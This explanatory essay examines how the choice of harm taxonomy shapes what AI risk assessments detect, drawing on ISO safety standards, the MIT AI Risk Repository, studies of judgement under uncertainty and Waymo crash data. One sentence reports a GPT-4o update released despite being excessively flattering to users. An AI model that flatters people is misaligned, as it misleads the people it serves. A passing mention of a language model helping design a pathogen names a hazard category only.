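# How the choice of harm taxonomy shapes what AI risk assessments detect

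## Harm, hazard and risk, and four ways of sorting AI harms

An AI risk assessment is a structured attempt to work out what damage an AI system could do, how likely that damage is, and whether to accept the risk. Developers carry out assessments before releasing a model, and hospitals and public agencies do so before adopting one. Every assessment depends on a harm taxonomy, a sorted list of the kinds of damage or wrong that the assessor counts as harm. Assessors either write this list down or leave it implicit in their choice of tests.

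Lists of AI harms fall into four broad families. Product-safety engineers focus on physical injury and damage. Much European regulation concerns fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. Some researchers study harm to society as a whole, while developers of the most capable models concentrate on catastrophe, such as mass deaths from an engineered disease. The choice of list matters because people usually test only for the harms on it.

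### The vocabulary of product safety

The standard definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for committees that draft safety standards. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk is the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and its severity. The probability depends on how many people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event happens, and how far anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

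A hypothetical hospital emergency department uses an AI triage assistant. A nurse types in a patient's symptoms and vital signs, and the assistant proposes an urgency level and a few possible diagnoses. Staff can also ask it medical questions in free text, because the vendor built it on a general-purpose language model. The hazard is the assistant's tendency to underrate the urgency of certain serious conditions. The hazardous event occurs when it classifies a man with a torn aorta as non-urgent, and the harm is his death.

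Suppose the department sees 100,000 patients a year, 2,000 of whom need treatment within the hour. The assistant under-rates the urgency of 3 per cent of these patients, which makes 60 hazardous events a year. If nurses catch nine in ten of the errors, six patients a year go untreated for too long. Risk also depends on severity, so six deaths and six longer hospital stays are very different risks even if they are equally probable.

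ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. It also warns that the public tends to understand "safe" as protected from all hazards, when it means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. The triage assistant could be safe in this sense and still do a kind of damage that nobody had recognised.

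Leone de Castris, in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, contrasts this product-safety meaning of "risk" with an organisational one. In the management standards ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894, risk is the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's own objectives. Under that definition, the hospital's exposure to lawsuits is a risk, and so is the chance that the assistant saves more money than planned. A patient's injury counts only if it affects the hospital's objectives. The product-safety meaning is more useful for comparing harm taxonomies because it starts from the person who gets hurt.

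The procedure in Guide 51 comes down to five steps:

1. Set the scope. The assessor names the users and the other people whom the system affects, states the intended use, and adds the misuse that ordinary human behaviour makes predictable. For the triage assistant, that includes a tired nurse who accepts every suggestion.
2. Identify the hazards, at each stage from installation to disposal.
3. Measure. The assessor estimates the probability and severity of each harm, with attention to differences between groups of users.
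4. Compare the estimate with a threshold, the level of risk that counts as tolerable.
5. Decide. If the risk is too high, the supplier reduces it and the assessor goes round again. Redesign comes first, then guards and protective devices, and only then warnings to the user.

A harm that nobody identifies at the second step gets no estimate at the third and meets no threshold at the fourth.

### What a taxonomy sorts by

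Two taxonomies can cover the same incidents yet share almost no headings, because they sort by different things. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and describes several of these sorting rules. IBM's risk atlas groups risks by where they originate, for example in the training data or in the output. The AI Vulnerability Database places security, ethics and performance problems along the stages of development. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes a draft taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST that sorts partly by principle, with guiding principles for trustworthy AI as one of its three top categories. The paper's own taxonomy sorts by type of harm, with nine main categories and 69 smaller ones.

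For an engineer who has to repair the triage assistant, sorting harms by origin is the most helpful approach because it points to the faulty training data. It is much less helpful to a hospital board that wants to know which patients will suffer.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sorts harms by type of damage. Its framework, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, grew out of a year spent annotating about 100 reported AI incidents. It divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm, such as a broken arm, a lost income or a wrecked car, is material, so a third party can observe and verify it afterwards. Intangible harm, such as discrimination, a breach of privacy or psychological suffering, may have visible consequences, but nobody can observe it directly. The framework also distinguishes a harm event, in which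 the harm occurred, from a harm issue, in which it did not but reasonably could have. To count as an AI harm, the event or issue must happen to some entity and follow directly from the behaviour of an AI system.

One incident can involve both tangible and intangible harm. In 2018 journalists discovered that the Dutch tax authority had used a risk prediction system to wrongly accuse thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The families lost their payments and many fell into debt, which are tangible harms. The system also counted a second nationality as a sign of high risk, so immigrant families were disproportionately accused, which Hoffmann and Frase class as an intangible harm.

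Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible from intangible harms for a practical reason. Annotators agreed most readily about deaths and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, and others would say that the fans or the referee suffered distress. When Hoffmann and Frase applied their framework to a public incident database, they stopped separating events from issues for intangible harms because the reports rarely held enough detail. The distinction between tangible and intangible therefore reflects how easily observers agree, which is no guide to how much a harm matters. An assessor who wants clean data will still be inclined to favour tangible harms.

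The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is the largest attempt to bring the competing lists together. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extracts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts them in two ways. Its Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI causes a risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment, with an "other" option for each. Its Domain Taxonomy has seven domains, split into 24 subdomains. The domains include discrimination and toxicity, misinformation, and malicious use.

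An earlier version, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), explains why two taxonomies were needed. Some frameworks dealt with how and when risks arise, others with specific hazards and harms, and neither sort of category fitted inside the other. For example, the Causal Taxonomy would classify both the triage assistant's missed diagnoses and its lower accuracy for one ethnic group as caused by an AI, unintentional and occurring after deployment, so only the Domain Taxonomy separates them.

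The way Slattery and colleagues built the Domain Taxonomy shows that even a careful, widely cited taxonomy can omit whole classes of risk that other researchers consider important. They started with Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy of language-model risks, which has six areas, and tried to fit every risk into it. Many risks didn't fit, most commonly those involving failures of AI systems themselves, security attacks, and competition or weak governance among developers, so the team expanded the taxonomy to include them. Slattery and colleagues also found that only eight of the 65 documents they had gathered by March 2025 explicitly defined risk.

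### The four families

Guide 51 is the model for the physical family. Its harms are injury, ill health and damage to property or the environment. For the triage assistant, the obvious harm is a missed diagnosis, which doctors can confirm and hospitals can count. Hoffmann and Frase give a similar case, patients misdiagnosed for cancer by a faulty diagnostic tool, as an example of tangible harm to identifiable people.

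The rights family starts from what the law protects. The European committee writing a risk-management standard to support the EU's AI Act changed Guide 51's definition of harm. Its May 2026 draft, prEN 18228, which appears in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, defines harm as injury or damage to health, or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment no longer counts on its own, but only when it can lead to injury or to interference with rights. (Guide 51's own definition covers only health, property and the environment, although Leone de Castris describes it as covering rights.) The draft's wording may still change, since DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), its German edition, was open for public comment until 11 November.

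In the triage case, the rights harm is lower accuracy for one ethnic group. If that group makes up a tenth of the 2,000 urgent patients, and the assistant under-rates 7.5 per cent of them and 2.5 per cent of everyone else, the overall error rate is still 3 per cent. A hospital that set a 3 per cent limit for all patients together would pass the system, although the group faces three times the error rate of other patients.

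Harm to society is harder to identify in any one patient or hospital. If every emergency department in the country adopted the assistant, and after ten years most clinicians could no longer triage well without it, each hospital's figures might still look good throughout. The loss would appear at national scale, perhaps on the day the system goes down. Critch and Russell's taxonomy of societal-scale risks belongs to this family. Abercrombie and colleagues describe it as a six-level scheme focused on accountability, which Critch and Russell derived by fault tree analysis, a method that works backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

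Catastrophic taxonomies select harms by size. One example is Hendrycks and colleagues' *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which is among the twenty most cited classifications in the count by Slattery and colleagues. The safety cases that developers write to justify deploying their most capable models are also concerned with harms on this scale. In the triage assistant, the relevant hazard is the free-text box, because someone with a hospital login could use it to get the underlying model's help in designing a pathogen.

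The families overlap in which outcomes they count as harm, and differ more in where they lead an assessor to look. A pandemic, for example, involves physical injury, so Guide 51's definition of harm covers it. But an assessor following Guide 51 would probably miss it at the first step, because few people would call bioweapon design a readily predictable misuse of a triage tool.

| Failure of the triage assistant | Family | In the CSET framework | Nearest MIT subdomain |
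|---|---|---|---|
| Missed diagnosis | Physical | Tangible: physical health | Lack of capability or robustness |
| Worse accuracy for one ethnic group | Rights | Intangible: differential treatment | Unequal performance across groups |
| Nationwide loss of clinicians' skill | Societal | No ready-made category; "other" | Loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Help with designing a pathogen | Catastrophic | A harm issue until someone uses the pathogen | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm |

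The MIT scheme has no domain for physical injury. The missed diagnosis falls under lack of capability, next to other unreliable behaviour that may have hurt nobody, so the headings don't show how many listed risks involve bodily harm. It is also safer to cite subdomains by name than by number, because Slattery and colleagues number the weapons subdomain 4.2, while the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, numbers it 4.3.

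### Wrongs without damage

The vocabulary of product safety handles the rights family badly in one respect, because a person can violate someone's right without causing damage. In the draft on iTeh Standards, the committee defines interference as an impairment of the protection that a right provides, and adds that it requires no material or immaterial detriment. If an engineer at the vendor reads a patient's triage notes without permission, closes the file and forgets it, the patient is no worse off, but the engineer has still interfered with the right to privacy, even if the patient never finds out. The committee makes the same point about covert surveillance.

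The idea is much older than AI. In *Ashby v White*, an English case of 1703, an official refused to let a qualified man vote. The man's preferred candidates won anyway, so the refusal caused him no loss that a court could measure. Chief Justice Holt said he should still have a remedy because the denial of the right was itself the injury, and the House of Lords agreed.

One can object that this only stretches the word "harm". If losing a vote or a secret is a loss, then there was damage, and if it is not, "harm" seems the wrong word. Philosophers and lawyers often separate the two ideas and speak of a wrong without harm. The European committee instead included such wrongs in its definition of harm. This has a practical advantage, because a vendor that follows the standard must put the unauthorised reading of patient notes through the same five steps as a missed diagnosis.

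It also makes the third step difficult. Risk combines probability with severity, and an assessor can rank injuries from a bruise to a death but has no such scale for a violation that leaves nobody worse off. A note to the committee's definition of severity says that the measure need not be numerical, which allows assessors to use judgement but gives them no method for doing so.

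## How a list of harms decides what an assessment can find

A harm can drop out of an assessment at five points. The list may have no category for it, or nobody may have built a test for its category. A test may measure the wrong unit, such as single answers when the damage builds up over years. The measured harm may fall below the assessor's threshold for counting it. And a result above the threshold may still not be enough to stop a release. The choice of taxonomy influences all five points, most visibly the first.

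### From category to release decision

Suppose the vendor of the triage assistant copies its list from Guide 51, whose headings are injury, ill health, and damage to property or the environment. No heading covers clinicians' gradual loss of skill, so an engineer who worries about it has nowhere to record it, and no colleague has the job of following it up. Someone could file the problem under ill health, since clinicians who have lost their skill will eventually hurt patients, but they would have to think of the problem first. People write lists of harms so that they don't have to rely on someone thinking of each one.

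When a taxonomy includes a harm, the choice of test for it tends to depend on which methods already exist. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, argue that assessors are most likely to detect the effects for which researchers have developed the most robust measures. Algorithmic fairness researchers have developed many ways to measure unequal treatment, but in the United States they have concentrated on groups protected by Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this focus partly to companies that want to limit their liability and agencies that need to show compliance. An assessor therefore has many methods for comparing error rates between men and women, but far fewer for measuring something like a loss of autonomy.

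Many tests also look only for malfunctions. As Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* points out, an algorithmic system can do harm when it works exactly as specified. Facial recognition errors can lead to wrongful arrests, but even an error-free system can frighten people away from a protest, and an accuracy test would not detect that harm.

The unit of measurement matters because different harms show up at different scales. A doctor can look at one output of the triage assistant and judge whether the urgency rating was too low. Following one patient through the department shows whether a nurse caught the error in time. A review of one incident might cover a night when the assistant failed and delayed treatment for a dozen people. Unequal accuracy, however, shows up only in figures for a population. A reviewer who reads the files of the 60 under-rated patients one at a time finds 60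 ordinary mistakes, and has to compare error rates between groups to see that one ethnic group's rate is three times as high.

A threshold can exclude a harm even when the assessor has measured it correctly. A developer that counts only mass deaths, for example, may set aside accurate figures for missed diagnoses. The threshold itself can also be wrong. Metcalf and colleagues give an example from environmental protection. Risk assessments helped regulators set limits on lead exposure, but researchers later found cognitive and behavioural effects in children at levels the limits had allowed.

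The effect of a result above the threshold depends on who has authority over the release. If a model fails a blocking evaluation, it can't be released. Any other result is advice that managers can overrule. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released an excessively flattering update to its GPT-4o model even though some testers were uneasy about it. Metcalf and colleagues find a similar weakness in human rights impact assessments, where the company usually commissions the assessment and decides which findings to act on.

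### Detection as a product of probabilities

Take a harm that a system really will cause. The probability that the assessment finds it and holds the system back is a product of five terms:

P(detection) = P(category) × P(test | category) × P(unit | test) × P(threshold | unit) × P(block | threshold)

The vertical bar means "given". P(test | category) is the probability that the assessor runs a suitable test, given that the list has a category for the harm. Each later term is also conditional on the harm having passed all the earlier points. Strictly speaking, blocking a release is a response to detection, but a known harm still reaches the public if nobody stops it.

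If each of the five terms is 0.9, the product is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so an assessment that does well at every point still misses about two harms in five. Perfect tests would raise the product only to 0.66, because the other four terms would still be 0.9. If P(category) is zero, the product is zero, so better tests cannot make up for a missing category.

Between these extremes, a given increase in one probability raises the product most when that probability is the lowest. With P(category) at 0.5 and the rest at 0.9, the product is 0.33. Raising P(category) by 0.1 adds almost 7 percentage points, while raising P(test | category) by the same amount adds less than 4. These numbers are only illustrations. Nobody can measure the true values for a real assessment without an independent record of the harms it missed.

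An average detection rate of 59 per cent can also describe two different situations. If every harm has a 59 per cent chance of detection each time, a second, independent assessment would raise the share detected to 83 per cent. But if the assessor reliably catches 59 per cent of harms and never catches the rest, because the list has no place for them, a second assessment from the same list would add nothing. Real assessments probably lie in between, but gaps in a taxonomy bring them closer to the second case. A hospital that hires two auditors who both work from Guide 51 gets less protection than it expects.

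The formula covers only harms that assessors find by working through a list. A tester looking for one problem may find another by accident, and journalists or patients may report harms nobody planned for. If these other routes have an independent 20 per cent chance of revealing a harm, a harm with no category has a 20 per cent chance of being found, rather than zero. However, patients' complaints usually come after the harm has occurred.

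### Small losses to many people

The unit and the threshold can each look reasonable but together exclude a large harm. For example, a personal-finance assistant might steer a million users towards unsuitable loans that cost them $2,000 each, or $2 billion in total. Suppose the assessor counts only harms of at least $1 billion per incident, a figure that also appears in California's 2025 law on the most capable models. If each bad loan is a separate incident, the assessment would exclude all of these losses. Adding more victims would not change this, because each incident would still be a $2,000 loss.

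Whether the losses reach the threshold depends largely on how "incident" is defined. If the definition refers to a cause, one could argue that the million losses belong together because they all result from the vendor's decision to release a faulty model. The total would then be twice the threshold. If the definition refers to an event, the vendor would have a stronger case for counting the losses separately. It would reply that nothing happened on any particular day, that the users took out different loans for different reasons, and that some of them would have borrowed badly anyway.

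The loss is also hard to detect in any one user's savings. Suppose people's savings typically rise or fall by about $10,000 a year for many reasons. A user who ends the year $2,000 poorer has no good grounds to blame the assistant. But if an assessor compares 10,000 users with 10,000 similar people who did not use it, the random differences mostly cancel out. The standard error of the comparison is about $141, so an average loss of $2,000 would be clear. The assessor needs the second group to estimate what would have happened without the product. Environmental assessors do something similar when they estimate a river's pollution with and without a proposed project. This kind of comparison is especially useful for algorithmic systems because their harms are, as Metcalf and colleagues describe them, "dispersed and aggregate".

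There are good reasons to give concentrated losses extra weight, but they don't justify a threshold per incident that gives dispersed losses none. A billion dollars lost in one town in one day can do more damage than the same sum spread over a country, because people who have lost everything cannot help one another recover. Investigators can also trace a sudden loss to its cause more easily. But dispersed losses can still be serious for the people who bear them, since $2,000 may be two months' rent for a poor household.

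Switching to population totals hides a different kind of harm: losses that are offset by other people's gains. If half a million users lose $2,000 each and another half million gain $3,000 each, the total is a gain of $500 million, which doesn't show that anyone lost money. To catch both kinds of harm, an assessor has to report the total and its distribution.

### How lists shape judgement

Most lists end with a heading such as "other", which can in principle hold any harm that lacks its own category. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people use such headings, and their results suggest that "other" is a poor substitute for a named category.

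The classic experiment used fault trees, diagrams that break a failure into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), drew a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Its seven branches included the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". One group saw the whole tree, imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start, and divided them among the branches. Another group did the same with three branches removed from the tree.

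People who saw the whole tree put about 8 per cent of the cases under "all other problems". People who saw the shortened tree should have put about 47 per cent there, because that category now included the cases from the missing branches. They put only 14 per cent there and spread the remaining cases over the branches they could see. Experienced garage mechanics made the same mistake less severely, giving "all other problems" about half the share it should have had. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two.

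Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation. On their account, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s is the support for a description, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when someone reads it. Breaking a description into parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, usually brings more evidence to mind and so raises its support. For instance, an assessor might feel equal support, say 30 units each, for "the main harm will be bodily injury" and "the main harm will be something else". The judged probability of injury is then 50 per cent. If someone spells out "something else" as discrimination, loss of skill and misuse, its support might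 rise to 60, and the probability of injury falls to 33 per cent. The assessor has learned nothing new about the system.

In one study, Tversky and Koehler asked students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. On average, the students put the probability of natural causes at 58 per cent. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three averages added up to 73 per cent. The effect was weaker when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, so asking "in how many hospitals out of a hundred?" may help a little. It is unlikely to eliminate the problem, because people misjudged the shortened fault tree even though they were estimating numbers of cars.

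Trained professionals also judge possibilities less likely when a list does not name them separately. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read a description of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half used a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50 per cent, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined average of 69 per cent. The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31 per cent with the short list and 16 per cent with the long one.

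Another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues is the most relevant to AI assessment because it concerned the decision to run a test. They gave 148 medical students the same description of a patient with fever and headache. Half of the students then read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other half read a sentence naming sinusitis and four more serious conditions. In the first group, 20 per cent recommended a head scan, compared with 32 per cent in the second. A longer list of possible harms could plausibly have a similar effect on an assessor deciding whether to pay for an extra evaluation.

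Hints may contribute to the effect in ordinary settings, but they cannot explain all of it. Participants who see a kidney infection on a list might assume that whoever wrote the list had a reason to include it. Tversky and Koehler tested this explanation by having people use the last digit of their own telephone number to choose a question about what percentage of couples have that number of children. The digit was obviously arbitrary, yet the average answers still added up to more than 100 per cent. In an AI assessment, the hint could also be misleading, since a vendor may have borrowed its list from a standard written for a different kind of product.

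Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, identified a further problem. People who divide probability among a list of events seem to begin with an equal share for each and then adjust too little for what they know. A simple version of the idea is

estimate = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief

where n is the number of headings, "belief" is what the person would say without a list, and w is the pull towards equal shares. Suppose an assessor believes that 40 per cent of a system's serious failures will be physical injuries, and that w is 0.5. If four of the six headings on a list are types of physical injury, the estimates for those four add up to 53 per cent. If only one of the six is physical, the estimate is 28 per cent. Both lists cover everything, so this distortion can occur even when no category is missing. Dividing one family of harms finely and another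 coarsely is enough.

Across five studies, Fox and Clemen found that people tend to spread probability evenly across the listed options, for both separate events and continuous quantities. The tendency was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. The Journalist's Resource describes a 2013 study in which Camerer and colleagues also found the effect in prediction markets, where traders bet money on future events.

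A recent replication suggests that the effect is real but smaller than the early studies implied. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich compared two wordings of the same question. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, while "Will the hottest day be Sunday?" suggests seven. With questions of the second kind, 49 per cent of people gave every possibility an equal share, against 19 per cent with the first. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans. Most of the results held up, with weaker effects, but they found no consistent support for the one study about choices instead of estimates, which had asked people whether to take a bet. That is a reason for caution about the head scans too, since a change in someone's estimate may not change what they do.

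None of these experiments studied people who assess AI systems, and the tasks differ. A car that won't start usually has one main cause, so the shares have to add up to 100 per cent, whereas an AI system can misdiagnose patients, discriminate and leak data at the same time. The participants worked alone for a few minutes, while an assessment team may have weeks, a database of past incidents and the system itself to experiment on. These differences should weaken the effects. But mechanics have seen thousands of cars that wouldn't start, and nobody has comparable experience of a new kind of model. Assessment teams also have to divide a fixed testing budget, so a tendency towards equal shares could affect how they allocate their hours. The experiments make it reasonable to expect that assessors will neglect whatever their list leaves under "other", but they don't show by how much.

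### Measured impacts and the harms people suffer

Metcalf and colleagues argue that assessments partly create what assessors measure. They distinguish harms, which people experience in their own circumstances, from "impacts", which are standardised measures that stand in for harms. In Data & Society's example of a hiring algorithm, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that someone unfairly fails to get a job.

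Two parties negotiate what counts as an impact. One has to give an account of the system, and the other, which Metcalf and colleagues call the forum, judges the account and can demand changes. The two have to agree on what to measure before either can use the results. Metcalf and colleagues call this process co-construction, but they still consider impacts real. Environmental assessors, for example, measure real pollutants in water. But the harm that matters is a child's illness or a spoiled crop, and it takes chemists, doctors and psychologists together to connect the pollutants with that harm.

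Organisations have reasons to prefer convenient measures. Canada's Treasury Board requires government agencies to complete a questionnaire before they use an automated decision system. The questions include whether the stakes are very high and whether the effects are reversible, and the answers are converted into a score and a risk tier. Metcalf and colleagues, like Canadian critics of the form, consider it shallow because it does not require an agency to explain how the system works or which measures it used. An agency can fill it in correctly without speaking to anyone whose benefits depend on the system.

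The most serious case that Metcalf and colleagues discuss is Facebook's role in Myanmar. In 2018 the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility assessed the company's effect on human rights there, using United Nations guidelines. It reported actual impacts on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. Under security, it noted that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that incited violence. About 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh in a conflict in which critics accused Facebook of playing a key role. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the assessment never mentioned the refugee crisis. It mentioned genocide twice, once in connection with Facebook's removal of military officials and once with help for victims.

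In terms of the five points, the Myanmar assessment had a suitable category but the wrong unit, because it described the condition of rights in a country instead of what had happened to particular people. Pressure from the assessment and the public still led Facebook to remove accounts linked to the military, including that of its commander-in-chief. A measure that is remote from the harm can therefore lead somebody to act, although in this case it came too late for the refugees.

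A child-protection system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows how a measure can also reproduce an existing injustice. The county wanted to identify children at risk of severe abuse, but the system predicted the actions of neighbours and officials: whether someone would refer a child to the agency again, and whether the agency would place the child in foster care. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks, whose analysis Metcalf and colleagues draw on, objected that the system would miss abuse that never reached the agency. It would also learn from any past unfairness in deciding which families to report and investigate. An assessor who checked the system's predictions against the agency's records could find them highly accurate and detect neither problem.

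This leads to what Metcalf and colleagues call the assessor's regress. An assessment is adequate if it detects the harms a system could cause, but people usually learn what those harms are by carrying out an assessment. For the same reason, nobody can calculate P(detection) for a real system from the assessment alone, because the denominator would be the full set of harms and the assessment lists only those somebody found.

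They propose drawing on more kinds of knowledge, above all from the people a system affects, and giving the forum real power to demand changes. They argue that no regulator or company can settle the list alone. This seems right for harms that people are already suffering. Families in Allegheny County know things about the agency that no engineer does. It is less convincing for harms that have not happened yet. Nobody has lived through a pandemic that began with a chatbot's advice, and patients who are content with their hospital's triage assistant may not know that their doctors are losing a skill. If nobody affected has met a harm before, they could all agree on a list that leaves it out, just as a committee of engineers could.

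## Assessments built on physical injury and damage

Engineers who assess physical harm can draw on decades of practice. System safety is the discipline of designing whole systems, including the people who operate them, so that the risk of harm stays acceptable. According to *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), it spread through industries such as nuclear power and aviation between the 1950s and the 1980s. For most of its history, the discipline defined harm as injury, death or damage to property, and it added environmental damage more recently.

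### From a hazard to an acceptable risk

These assessments begin with hazard analysis, a search for the conditions that could lead to a loss. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses the engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if it coincides with the worst conditions around it. By this definition, a car driving at speed through a lane closed for roadworks is in a hazardous state even if the lane is empty, because in the worst case a worker would be standing there.

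Engineers then rank the hazards. Carmakers rate each hazardous event on three scales under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles.

| Rating | Severity | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | At least 99% of people could avoid the harm |
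| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | At least 90% could |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1–10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | – | Over 10% of driving time | – |

An event rated zero on any scale needs no special safety measures. For other events, the standard provides a lookup table that is equivalent to adding the three ratings. A total of 10 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, the strictest. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. Brakes that fail at high speed score 3 + 4 + 3, which is level D. Losing both headlights on a dark road might score 3 + 3 + 2, which is level B. Adding the ratings is a crude way of multiplying probabilities, because each step in exposure or controllability represents roughly a factor of ten.

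The level determines how much work the carmaker must do and how much risk may remain afterwards. For level D, the standard suggests a target of less than one dangerous hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. A million cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, could therefore have up to four such failures a year and still meet the target. Somebody has to decide whether this remaining risk is acceptable. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, point out that there is no universal standard for this, and that what counts as acceptable varies by industry and application.

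ISO 26262 is narrower than Guide 51 because it covers only harm to people's health. An engineer can give a fault that wrecks an empty parked car a severity of 0. A fault that leaks recordings of passengers' conversations also gets a 0, and its analysis stops there. The standard also covers only malfunctions. A driverless car can be dangerous even when every component works, for example when its software misreads a row of traffic cones. Carmakers use a separate standard, ISO 21448, for such hazards.

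### Why injuries are easy to measure

Fearnley and colleagues give several reasons why safety engineers have concentrated on physical harm. Almost everyone agrees that injuring people is bad, so a regulator can act on injuries without taking a political side. Injuries are also tangible, which makes them easier to identify and measure than a loss of autonomy. Hoffmann and Frase found that observers tend to agree about them.

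Engineers can also divide the number of injuries by miles driven or patients treated to compare two products, or the same product in different years. They can usually trace an injury to its cause, since an accident that breaks someone's leg happens at a known time and place and often leaves wreckage to examine.

Attribution is the least reliable of these advantages for AI systems. Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* explains that causes are hard to trace because AI is opaque and interacts in complex ways with its surroundings. For example, if a patient dies after a clinician makes the final decision with advice from an AI system, the death may result from the training data, the advice or the clinician's judgement.

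### Driverless cars

Waymo, an American robotaxi company, compares its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles with no human driver. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's finding that its cars had 841 fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent.

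These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had about 185. A count of 185 could plausibly vary by about 27 in either direction by chance, so if the human benchmark is right, the true reduction is between about 79 and 85 per cent. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, so the count doesn't depend on deciding who was to blame.

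On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways over two incidents described in the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on another freeway. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions.

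Both sides could be right, because the company was counting accidents and the department was looking at a hazard. The ISO 26262 scales are meant for malfunctions, but they give a rough idea of how serious the hazard was. A car at freeway speed could kill a worker on foot, so severity is 3. Controllability is also 3, because the car has no driver and a worker would have little time to jump clear. If cars encounter closures during less than 1 per cent of their driving, exposure is 2, and the total of 8 gives level B. A slightly higher exposure would give level C.

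The lack of injuries is weak evidence that entering a closure is harmless. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, and described more than a dozen earlier incursions in a federal recall report in June. Suppose 16 cars have entered closures without injuring anyone. Even if each incursion had a 17 per cent chance of causing an injury, 16 incursions would still cause none about one time in twenty.

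The 82 per cent figure is also poor evidence about freeways. An earlier version of the company's comparison, with data up to December 2025, used Waymo's human benchmarks for surface streets, and Waymo had offered public freeway rides only since that November. Analysts have raised other limits, including the rarity of catastrophic crashes (Quartz, 2026). For example, Waymo's 95 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injuries is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

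A surface-street benchmark can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways. If they are, the state's ban will move some passengers into more dangerous cars, and nobody will trace the resulting injuries to the regulator. But the people most at risk in a closure are road workers, who gain little from a safer taxi ride.

Injuries from a delayed emergency response are harder to count. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department logged dozens of cases in which Waymo and Cruise robotaxis got in the way of its crews. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a later CNN investigation that found continuing disruption to emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance by two minutes and the patient dies, no collision has occurred, and a doctor may be unable to tell whether the delay contributed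 to the death. An engineer using ISO 26262 would probably overlook this patient too, because the standard directs attention to people in the vehicle and other road users nearby.

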